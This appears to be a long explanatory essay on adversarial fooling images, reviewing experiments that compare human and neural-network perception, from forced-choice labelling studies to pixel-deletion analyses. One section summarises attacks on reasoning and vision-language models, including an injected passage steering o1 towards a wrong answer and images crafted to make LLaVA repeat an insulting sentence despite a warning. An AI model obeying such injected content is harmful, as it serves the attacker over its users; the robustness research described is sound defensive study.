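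Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 patterned images and offered participants four labels for each, the network's own and three foils, so chance agreement was 25%. With randomly drawn foils, agreement was 49.8%, which repeats Zhou and Firestone's basic result with new participants. When another group saw foils that shared some visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the image AlexNet labelled "volcano" was a glowing orange curve, and its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

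AlexNet had chosen "volcano" with over 99% confidence although those rivals were all among its 1,000 classes. For people, the orange curve narrowed the answer down to a group of glowing things, but not much further. This is a real difference between people and the network, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as Firestone objects in the reviews, the researchers picked the best-fitting foils by eye and then found that other people agreed with them. The researchers accept this danger and do not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels.

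A second experiment kept random foils and changed the images. Nguyen and colleagues had made several images for each class. For each of ten classes, a separate group of 100 people picked which of five images looked most like the class and which looked least like it. New participants then saw either the ten best images or the ten worst. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, though the networks were equally confident about both sets. The researchers write in their response to the reviews that agreement on "tile roof" fell from 75% to about 17% when they swapped one image for another.

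So these images don't show that people and AlexNet share an idea of what a tile roof looks like. On the worst images, people scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have seen something that pointed to another label. The experiment used only the extremes, so it can't show how people would score on a typical fooling image. Zhou and Firestone had expected a mixture. In their own first experiment, people rejected the network's label for three of the 48 images even when the alternative was random.

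Another of the five experiments bears on a conjecture of Zhou and Firestone, which they call "knowable noise". It holds that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the named class if three conditions are met:

- The noise is visible.
- The image is robust and transfers to other networks.
- The network under attack recognises ordinary images about as well as people do.

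Dujmović and colleagues went through 10,000 evolved images and chose 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People again picked the networks' label more often than the 25% expected by chance when the foils were random, but slightly and significantly less often than chance when the foils were competitive.

The result with random foils fits a weak form of the conjecture, in which people see some resemblance between the image and the network's label. The result with the other foils counts against any stronger form, although the method made a low score likely. The researchers had asked 20 people what they saw in each image and used the answers to guide their choice of foils, so the foils could resemble what people had said they saw. They had also removed any image that plainly showed its class. Still, two networks picked at random agreed on more than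 90% of these images, and people agreed with the networks far less often. A pattern can evidently transfer well between networks without leading people to the same label.

### The static-like digits

The most direct test of the hidden-digit reading would show people the kind of image that LeNet labelled a 4 and ask which digit it shows. Zhou and Firestone did not run this test, and instead used altered images of real digits. In the reviews, Firestone explains that Nguyen and colleagues gave more prominence to their ImageNet images, and that researchers seldom propose networks trained on MNIST as models of human vision.

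Dujmović and colleagues showed 198 people static and patterned images made to fool either a digit network or an ImageNet network, with ten images of each of the four kinds. For each image, people chose from the same ten labels used for the rest of its collection, so they would match the network's label 10% of the time by chance. They chose the network's label about 26% of the time for the ImageNet images. In their response to the reviews, the researchers reported 13.53% for the patterned digit images and 10.43% for the digit static.

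People's accuracy on the static images was indistinguishable from guessing, and the test was sensitive enough to make that result informative. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about ±0.8 percentage points. If everyone had identified the label for just one of the ten images and guessed at the others, the average would have been 19%.

Agreement on the patterned digit images was slightly above chance. The researchers attributed this to bias, because people answered "0" or "1" unusually often. When they excluded the images that the network had labelled 0 or 1, agreement on the other 16 of the 20 digit images was 10.2%, which they call exact chance. But chance for those images was somewhat lower, because people gave 31% of their answers to 0 and 1, leaving 69% for the other eight digits, or about 8.6% each. A few images probably did contain a weak clue. People could use the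 vertical bars that Nguyen and colleagues noticed in their patterned 1s, for example, but those images were among the ones the researchers excluded.

For the digit static, the result goes against the idea that each image contains a faint but legible digit, or a small patch that people would recognise when made to choose. The diagnostic-pixel explanation predicts this result. A digit too faint to see is still possible, because Dujmović and colleagues did not blur or shrink the images to bring out faint strokes. They also tested only ten images.

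People did better with ImageNet static than with digit static, even though digits are simpler. One likely reason is that the ImageNet images are in colour. A reddish smudge can favour "robin" over "centipede" without having the shape of either. Handwritten digits differ only in shape, so grey static gives no such clue. If this is right, some of the agreement on ImageNet static came from clues much cruder than a hidden object.

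#### Static that nobody could match

Some ImageNet static gives people no clue to the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues generated static by gradient ascent from random pixels until AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. People saw three of these images with five photographs of one class and picked the image that best matched the photographs. They agreed with both networks at the chance level of 33.3%, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

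Firestone calls this the paper's most interesting contribution and accepts that people performed at chance. He replies that the limit may be people's eyesight rather than how they recognise objects. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas an eye can't resolve very small differences in brightness. He points to other work in which researchers built properties of the primate retina into a network before attacking it, and the resulting images looked quite decipherable to people.

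Dujmović and colleagues answer that acuity can't be the main explanation for such disagreements, because the same evolutionary search produced both images that people matched and images that they didn't, and some other attacks fool networks with visible changes of colour or pose. Both are good points about adversarial images in general, but neither addresses this particular static. The gradient method stops as soon as the network is confident enough, so it may have left the random pixels almost unchanged. A fair test of the eyesight explanation would be to subtract the starting noise, magnify what the method added and show people the result. There is some reason to expect the explanation to fail, since people couldn't readily connect the plainly visible pattern from Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s with either digit.

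### What the two teams still disagree about

The comments in the eLife reviews are the nearest thing to a reply from Zhou and Firestone. Firestone mainly objects that the critics attack a claim the original paper never made. He and Zhou wanted to refute the statement that the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and every average in the reanalysis is still above chance. According to Firestone, Nguyen wrote to them that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

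Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues claimed only that such images can be produced, which remains true, and also noted that people can recognise some of them once they know the label. They seem right about the wording. The claim that some images are unrecognisable holds even if people can recognise many others, and people's scores on the digit static support it. Firestone is also right that nobody knew which images people could decipher until he and Zhou tested them.

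They also disagree about whether the original paper explained the results by superficial features. Firestone writes that he and Zhou had always held that people made educated guesses from colour and similar features. The Bristol team answers that Zhou and Firestone raised this possibility only to reject it, based on the experiment with second-choice labels. The published text supports the Bristol team, since it introduces "superficial commonalities" as a worry and then reports "deeper features" as the finding.

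Whether a feature is superficial may matter less than both teams assume. If AlexNet calls the golden blob a bagel because it is round and golden, a person who picks "bagel" for that reason is using the same information, however shallow. If AlexNet relies on some fine texture instead, the person matches its label using different information. The agreement score would be the same in both cases.

### The same method with sound

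In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used a forced-choice test with an audio version of fooling images. Other researchers had run spoken commands through a program that removed the features a speech recogniser didn't use. The recogniser still identified the commands, but no listener could write them down, and the researchers called the clips unintelligible.

Lepori and Firestone used the same method to make new clips and ran five experiments, each with 100 people. In one, people heard 54 clips, each paired with the same clip played backwards, and had to say which contained English. A reversed clip has the same length, loudness and pitch, so it is a much better control than a random foil. People could tell the difference, and they could also supply the last word of familiar phrases and answer simple sums without being told which words they would hear.

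This shows how badly free description can underestimate what people perceive. It is less helpful for deciding whether static contains anything to find, because each clip began as real speech and so, like the noisy baseball, certainly did contain something. The speech recogniser was also not a neural network.

### Agreement without a shared clue

When people beat chance against fair foils, they must be using something in the image that is related to the class. This is well established for many patterned images and for the eight pieces of ImageNet static, so "meaningless to people" is too strong a description of them. But people can do this without recognizing the image as a member of the class. Zhou and Firestone compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to actually be one.

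Finding out whether the network used the same clue requires a different test. If people match a piece of static to "robin" because of a red patch, their agreement should drop sharply when the picture is turned grey, while a network that relies on something else might stay almost as confident. Covering the small central objects would be a similar test. Neither team altered the images in this way and then compared the effects on people and the network.

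## Comparing people and networks on equal terms

Giving people the network's labels removes one difference between them and the network, but people can still look at the picture for as long as they like. In the 2015 discussion that led to the noisy-baseball argument, the writer of the original essay argued that this unlimited viewing time also makes the comparison unfair.

### A flash and a button

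In feedforward networks such as AlexNet, signals pass through the layers once, from the pixels to the class scores. The writer compared this with the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of human vision, when signals make roughly one pass from the first visual area of the brain to the areas that choose a response. With more time, a person can also search their memory and reason in several steps. Showing a picture for only about 100 milliseconds and requiring an immediate button press prevents most of this processing. The writer held that a feedforward network is comparable only to people tested in this way.

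He expected people in such a test to make more mistakes than networks when there are many categories, though probably fewer on basic recognition. He also thought that networks used about a thousandth as many neurons and connections as the brain. And he objected that ImageNet training penalizes a network as much for confusing two breeds of dog as for confusing a dog with a cat.

The search that makes fooling images is also unequal because it needs a copy of the system that it can test thousands of times. The equivalent for a person would be to flash a picture, note which button the person presses, turn back time and flash a slightly different picture. Nobody can do this, so nobody knows what such a search would find. The writer suspected that random variation in the brain would make people harder to attack this way, and that randomness might protect networks too.

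Another participant replied that answering quickly is a weak defence for mistakes that people find obvious, such as labelling a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. He also asked for evidence that hurried people do worse than networks on pictures from outside ImageNet. The writer cited a study in which networks from 2013 rivalled a high-level visual area in monkeys' brains. The study supports the comparison with fast vision but doesn't answer the complaint about obvious mistakes.

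Both sides can be right, because they were judging different things. The extra time people had to look matters a great deal for judging whether a network recognises objects in a fundamentally unhuman way. It matters much less for deciding whether to trust the network's label, since a person labelling the picture instead would normally have time to look again.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists face similar problems when they compare adults with infants or animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular situation. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they only have to watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something.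 They know something about gravity, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. That result made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

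Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, place machine limits on people, or give each a task suited to it. He cites his forced-choice experiments with Zhou as an example of placing machine limits on people.

The distinction raises the possibility that LeNet's internal layers separate static from digits even though its output cannot express "no digit". If so, the wrong label would partly reflect the limited answers LeNet can give. But almost any failure can be excused by naming some constraint, and the excuse counts only if removing the constraint changes the behaviour, as it did for the babies but not for Nim. Even if the excuse holds, anyone who uses the classifier still gets only its performance.

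The human side of the comparison needs the same care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", or scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. ImageNet's classes, for example, include "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which many people could not tell from other retrievers, so "human performance" on the full list is not the performance of a typical person.

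### What has to match

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, offer a checklist for this kind of experiment:

- Isolate the property under study, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Align the conditions of the test.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary for it.
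- Test whether the result holds for other tasks and pictures.
- Resist the habit of interpreting a machine's behaviour in human terms.

For fooling images, aligning the conditions means dealing with at least five differences.

| What must match | A person looking normally | A classifier like AlexNet | How to bring them closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Any answer, including "noise" | A fixed list of classes | Give people the list, or give the network a way to decline |
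| Instructions | "What is this?" | In effect, "Which class fits best?" | Ask people for the best-fitting label |
| Time | Several looks, and time to think | One pass through the layers | Flash the picture, or give the network more processing |
| Image quality | A screen and an eye, which both lose detail | Exact pixel values | Filter the network's input through a model of the eye |
| Prior experience | Years of moving, three-dimensional scenes | Labelled still pictures | Give the network more varied training |

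Image quality can make a comparison between people and networks unfair. The change that makes a network label the panda a "gibbon" is smaller than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file, so a standard file cannot store it. We therefore cannot learn how people recognise pandas from their failure to notice such a change. People can easily see most evolved static, so this problem does not arise there, though it may arise for any faint pattern within the static.

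Prior experience is harder to match. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside what they already know about how pedestrians look and behave. People also get tired, whereas a researcher can run an algorithm on the same task as often as needed.

Funke and colleagues show how much these details matter by repeating an experiment on small pieces of photographs. The original researchers cropped or blurred a picture step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell sharply, by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.14 for computer vision programs on the same pieces. The original researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack.

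But those pieces came from a search for the smallest ones that people could recognise. Funke and colleagues ran a similar search using a network, BagNet-33, and found a drop of 0.99 on the pieces it selected. The sudden drop therefore isn't unique to people. People and the network still differed in which pieces they could recognise, and that difference is important for fooling images. BagNet-33 gave one small piece of a picture of glasses a probability of 0.9999, then only 0.0002 after the next reduction. This fits the small-region account's claim that a fragment can account for almost all of a network's confidence, although BagNet-33 is unusual in that it can only combine evidence from small patches.

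In another of their experiments, people and a ResNet-50 network had to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. When the lines were white instead of black, people scored 91%, but changes in line colour brought the network close to chance. Another network, BagNet-33, reached almost 90% on the original drawings by using small clues, such as the end of a short line, without following the outline. So an unfair test can also make a network look more human than it is, by leaving in a cue that people would never think of using.

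A difference that survives fair conditions may still disappear with a better network. Firestone's main example of a lasting difference was judging whether two shapes are the same or different. People find this task easy, but nine networks had stayed at or near chance on it. Funke and colleagues then got high accuracy with 28,000 training examples from ResNet-50, a network with more layers that had been pretrained on ImageNet. With only 1,000 examples, it still did worse on these problems than on problems about position. The original networks did fail, but because of their small size and their training rather than a limit of feedforward networks in general.

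### Photographs seen for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the viewing-time argument in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage so that networks would choose the other label in each pair. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice but normally leaves the object recognisable.

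The researchers also tried to match image quality. They made the alterations using ten networks and added a first layer to each that blurred the picture more strongly towards the edges, roughly as the eye does. They used an altered photograph in the main test only if it fooled all ten networks.

Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross in the middle of a screen. A photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which interrupted further processing of the picture. The participant had more than two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", which is less strict than the instant response imagined in 2015.

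People might make more mistakes on altered photographs just because the alteration spoiled the picture. To test this, the researchers added the same alteration upside down to other copies of the photographs. The flipped version is just as strong, but its details no longer line up with the object. It changed two further networks' labels for fewer than 1.5% of the photographs, while the unflipped version succeeded on 57% to 89%.

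People were less accurate with the attack than with the flipped version. This held for 22 of 35 people with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, with the same numbers of people. It reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack.

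In another part of the 2018 study, neither choice was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The maximum change for these pictures was 40. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attack's target more than half the time. This bias was clear in their quick answers but not statistically significant in their slowest ones. This is good evidence that the alterations did more than blur the picture, because blurring an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

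Firestone presents the study by Elsayed and colleagues as showing the value of a humanlike "eye". This claim needs more evidence, because the experiment also used ten networks at once and large alterations, and people did not see attacks made without the eye layer. The researchers compared these factors only informally, on one photograph of a cat, which they left out of the experiment. Firestone also writes that such attacks fool human vision. That is true of some photographs, including a spider that many people took for a snake, but across all the photographs the attack added only a few errors per hundred answers.

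It's also unclear how much the short viewing time contributed. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that signals travelling back from later to earlier visual areas may protect people who have more time. But Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test online with no time limit and still found an error rate of 13.5% with the attack, compared with 8.9% with the flipped version. This 4.6-point difference is within the range for brief viewing, though the tests used different people and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable. Veerabadran and colleagues also raise a less interesting explanation, that the attack may hide parts of the picture that people need and that the flipped version leaves visible.

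### Small changes and unlimited viewing

To avoid these problems, Veerabadran and colleagues ran further experiments with weaker alterations, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. People saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. Three of the experiments each had about 390 participants and compared the versions in different ways:

- In one, the photograph already showed the class in question. The researchers had altered one version to raise the networks' score for that class and the other to lower it. For two pictures of a cat, people had to say which was more catlike.
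- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version contained an attack towards "cat", for example, and the other contained the same alteration flipped from left to right.
- In the last, the two versions had different targets, such as "cat" and "truck". People sometimes had to pick the more catlike version and sometimes the more trucklike one.

The last design is the most convincing. When the question changed, people's choices shifted towards the picture that networks would choose. If people had always chosen whichever picture looked more distorted, changing the question wouldn't have changed their answer.

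The bias was consistent but small. With different targets, people chose the networks' answer about 55% to 57% of the time, averaged over the four strengths of alteration, compared with 50% by chance. In the experiment with pictures that already showed the class, they chose it 53% to 55% of the time. Stronger alterations had more effect. Participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*).

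At the weakest setting, which changed no brightness value by more than 2, people followed the attack in 52% of trials when the two versions had different targets. A network followed it in 85.3% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison is unusually fair because people and the network chose between the same two pictures and neither had been used to make the attack.

Veerabadran and colleagues mention that inattention pulls people's choices towards 50%, but this can't explain much of the gap. If people followed the attack as often as the network did whenever they paid attention, they would have to guess in about 94% of the trials to average 52%. The researchers also used obvious test questions to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

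A single pair of pictures can misrepresent the average effect. In his FAR.AI talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked the audience which of two pictures was more catlike. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the picture with the attack towards "cat", a split of roughly 60 to 40. He then reported that attacks of that strength produced a bias of only 2 to 3% in the experiment. Audience members could also see one another's hands.

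Attacks made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet, both biased people, at 52.5% and 51.5% respectively. When people compared the two directly, they found the transformer's pictures more like the target class. Edges may be part of what people were responding to. The transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures with stronger edges in the alteration, though the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

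That conclusion supports one part of the small-region account, the idea that a picture can contain a trace of a class that people don't consciously notice. It gives less support to the idea that the trace is confined to a small region, since these alterations cover the whole photograph. The experiments also tested people on perturbed images, not on static or evolved patterns. Most importantly, a slight preference between two pictures of an omelette is very different from a confident misreading. People still clearly saw an omelette, while the networks changed their label to "cat" or "truck".

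### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Attacks made for networks may underestimate how vulnerable a brain is, because they weren't tailored to it. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Guo and colleagues came closer to equal treatment by attacking the visual system of macaque monkeys directly. They altered photographs, within a fixed limit, to make particular neurons respond as strongly as possible in the wrong way. Some of these neurons normally responded most to a pressure gauge, but an altered photograph of a dog made them respond more strongly than any real photograph of a gauge did.

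The researchers report that these neurons were about as easy to mislead as units in adversarially trained networks. This is evidence against the belief that copying the brain's visual neurons would be enough to make networks robust. It also suggests that people seem robust partly because nobody can run the same search on them.

However, the comparison was with specially trained networks, which resist perturbations much better than AlexNet does. Misleading some neurons also may not mislead the monkey, because many neurons contribute to a decision and the others may still carry enough correct information. The neurons were also responding to brief views, of about 100 milliseconds. The experiment did not establish whether the monkeys would have mistaken the dog for something else, let alone after a longer look.

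### Giving networks time to think

The opposite way to match conditions is to give networks something like the extra time people have. Researchers can do this with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, by varying how much computation the models use for each question.

In early 2025, OpenAI researchers tested this on versions of o1, one of the first such models, without giving them special training against the attacks (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). In one text test, they told a model to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In many tests with one clear correct answer, more reasoning pushed the attacker's success rate towards zero. Where the rules were ambiguous, as with some requests for harmful information, attackers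 could still find loopholes however long the model reasoned.

The improvement was much smaller with perturbed photographs. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures that other people had altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most reasoning reported. Extra time therefore prevented only about 15% of the successful attacks, even though the pictures had been made to fool a different model.

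Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning can make smaller, openly available models more robust. But they found that it consistently makes a model less robust if the intermediate steps are accessible.

McDonald and colleagues propose that the results with images were weak because a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it still represents the attacked picture well enough to follow instructions about it. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures: one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a great deal. Each model had to describe a photograph that contained an insulting sentence, while the attack was designed to make it repeat the sentence. The researchers then added a warning to disregard any text in the picture.

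The resistance score is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's sentence. After 300 steps of the attack, the warning raised the most heavily trained version's score from 12.4 to 21.1. It barely changed the moderately trained version's score, from 7.0 to 7.2. The ordinary version did worse with the warning, and the attack succeeded completely. These are averages of only two runs, but the difference between the models is large.

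InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern. It gained little robustness from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues retrained the part that processes the picture. One attacked photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly.

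This exposes a problem with treating computing time as viewing time. When people look longer, they move their eyes and take in the picture again, and later visual areas can influence earlier ones. Models such as InternVL process the picture first and then reason about the result. If the first step loses the snout, further reasoning may just build on the mistake. A fairer equivalent of a second look would let the model return to the picture and process it differently. These experiments also tested models from 2024 and 2025 on perturbed photographs, so it remains open whether reasoning would help a current model reject evolved static.

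### Attacked pictures that people also misread

Better training helps more than extra reasoning, but it takes a lot of computation. Zaremba and colleagues describe a network with about a billion parameters that other researchers gave adversarial training on about 5 billion examples. It correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 71% of photographs that an attack had changed by at most 4 brightness steps. People would rarely notice such a change, let alone call the object something else, so a gap of about 13 percentage points between people and the network remained even after this training.

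Some attacks on well-trained networks change the picture in ways that people recognise. McDonald and colleagues tried to alter a photograph of a football so that LLaVA models would answer "cube" when asked about its shape. The successful attack on the ordinary model looked like noise and left the ball round, while the attack on the most robust model succeeded only by making the ball look boxy. When the researchers also told that model to rely on a sentence describing the ball as round, the attack took many more steps and produced a more convincing cube.

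At that point, "cube" may no longer be a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues examined this problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their best network classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly, and they predicted that larger networks and more training would raise this to only about 90%. From a small test on the pictures that had fooled their network, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original labels.

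If that estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 points that the network lost came from pictures that people also misread, and it would be unfair to count those against the network. It lost the other 16 points on pictures that people could still classify correctly, even though it had been trained specifically to prevent such errors. The estimate applies to very small pictures, where a limited change can hide an object more easily than in a large photograph.

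### How much of the gap closes

Testing people and networks under the same conditions greatly reduces the difference between them in some comparisons and barely reduces it in others. The supposed difference in how suddenly people and machines stop recognising shrinking pictures disappeared under matched conditions. Perturbed photographs, which were claimed not to affect people, measurably biased them in the same direction as the networks' errors. But even when people and the network had the same two pictures and the same choice, the weakest attack shifted the network's responses almost 18 times as far as people's.

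Fooling images have been tested less completely. Forced-choice experiments gave people the same options as the networks and, to some extent, the same instructions. This narrowed the gap between people and networks for some ImageNet images, but not for the digit static in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* None of the brief-viewing experiments used any static, so the argument from 2015 has not been tested on the pictures that prompted it.

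The missing experiment would be fairly simple. People could see static for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and press a button for one of two classes. Half of the pictures would come from a search for each class, so that a general preference for one button could not produce a good score. If people chose the networks' label more often after a flash than after a long look, that would mean fast human vision responds to static in some of the same ways as the networks. A chance score in both conditions would suggest that viewing time does not explain the difference between people and networks.

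Neither result would explain the network's confidence, because a person who presses "robin" after a brief flash may know that they are guessing.

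## Which parts of an image networks rely on

If the small-region account explains fooling images, a small part of an ordinary photograph should also be enough to produce the label with high confidence, and the rest should make little difference. Photographs are easier to study than static because people agree on what they show and where the object is.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that processes each small square patch of a picture separately, so it cannot relate distant parts to each other. The network describes each patch with 2,048 numbers and turns these into a score for each of the 1,000 classes. It then averages each class's scores over all the patches, and softmax converts the averages into percentages.

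The averaging ignores where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

The table shows the accuracy of BagNets on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes. The figures for 9-pixel patches and for an ordinary ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which reports slightly lower accuracy than the table does for the two larger patch sizes.

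| Width of each patch | Share of the picture's area | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.9% |

Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough for a network to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. A network can evidently do well on ImageNet without information about how an object's parts fit together.

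Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could trace each label to particular patches. Many patches showed sensible features, such as a flamingo's beak or an animal's eyes and legs, and the network largely ignored the forest behind a deer. Others did not show the object at all. The strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. Printed text counted as evidence for "book jacket", and both a BagNet and VGG-16, an ordinary network, gave that label to a picture of a miniskirt that contained prominent letters.

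Unlike a BagNet, an ordinary network doesn't have to classify an image by adding up evidence from separate patches. To see how similar the two are, Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on scrambled pictures that kept the small-scale patterns but lost the overall arrangement. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the pictures hard to recognise. They also found that covering several patches of a photograph at once, if the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, changed VGG-16's score by close to the sum of the effects of covering each one alone. In deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of covering one patch depended more on distant parts of the image. Adding up patches therefore describes VGG-16 fairly well, but these later networks less well.

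Averaging also makes it hard for one small region to produce near certainty. With 1,000 classes, a confidence of 99.99% requires a lead of about 16 points in the average score. If the patches that favour a class fill the picture, each needs a lead of about 16 points, but if they make up only 5% of it and the rest are neutral, each needs about 320. Repeating the same pattern across the frame is therefore a good way to reach high confidence, and Nguyen and colleagues found that removing repeated elements often lowered AlexNet's confidence. A single patch can still determine the class, as the attacks on the corners of photographs demonstrate, but only with a very strong score.

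### Small pieces that people recognise

People, like networks, can name an object from a small piece of a picture, although the small-region account says that people judge the whole picture. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest such pieces in the experiment that Funke and colleagues later re-examined.

Reducing these minimal pieces slightly further made them unrecognisable to most people, while computer vision programs showed a much smaller drop in recognition. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*, the programs also did not learn to recognise minimal pieces as well as people do. The sudden drop turned out not to be unique to people, but the experiment still shows that people can recognise an object from pieces that a program cannot.

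To understand fooling images, we need to know which pieces of an image are enough for a network to classify it, since those pieces may be meaningless to a person.

### Deleting pixels until little is left

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, began with ordinary photographs and removed as much as they could without losing the network's label. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, their program worked as follows:

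1. It hides each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, and records the network's confidence in its original label.
2. It permanently hides the pixel whose loss matters least.
3. It repeats this until no pixels remain.
4. It then keeps only the pixels that lasted longest, using as few as will give the label at least 99% confidence.

ImageNet photographs have too many pixels for this, so Carter and colleagues used the network's gradients to hide many pixels at a time.

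On average, fewer than 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture's pixels (about 50 out of 1,024) were enough for a network to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then reduced every picture to exactly 5% of its pixels. The first three columns of figures in the table give the accuracy of networks trained on whole pictures. The last two give the accuracy of new networks trained and tested only on reduced pictures.

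| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole pictures. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced pictures got 19.2% right on average. Guessing would get 10% right, and people get roughly 94% right on complete pictures. Colour may explain why the four people did better than guessing, since a patch of blue sky suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

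These reduced pictures are very close to fooling images, because people can make out almost nothing in them, yet the networks label them with near certainty. They also resemble the nearly black SPOOF pictures, except that SPOOF could use any colours, whereas this search could only delete parts of a real photograph. Carter and colleagues call the problem overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the picture that means nothing to people.

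They argue that the selected pixels contain real regularities of the data set, because new networks could learn from them and then classify reduced test pictures. I think this conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The program selected the pixels, in the test pictures too, by checking which ones preserved the first network's label. The positions of the surviving pixels may therefore reveal that label regardless of their colours, and a new network could learn to use those positions. The random pixels avoid this problem because their positions carry no information about the class, and they still allowed an accuracy of 50% to 54%. Scattered pixels evidently contain real information, but much less than the results with selected pixels suggest.

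The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of pictures reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it, but another ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. If the pixels had contained a small but real likeness of a frog or a truck, a second network of the same design should have done much better.

On ImageNet, Inception V3 needed an average of 9.14% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the border, outside the object. They followed the plate and table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and showed sky in one of a traffic light.

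This does not prove that the network ignores the panda when the whole photograph is present. The bamboo was sufficient, but the panda's face might have been too. Which pixels survive also depends partly on the method. Two deletion programs left different pixels of the same CIFAR-10 pictures, and in one case a cluster along the bottom edge came from how the program broke ties. Brendel and Bethge's method, which counts every patch, placed most of the evidence around the objects.

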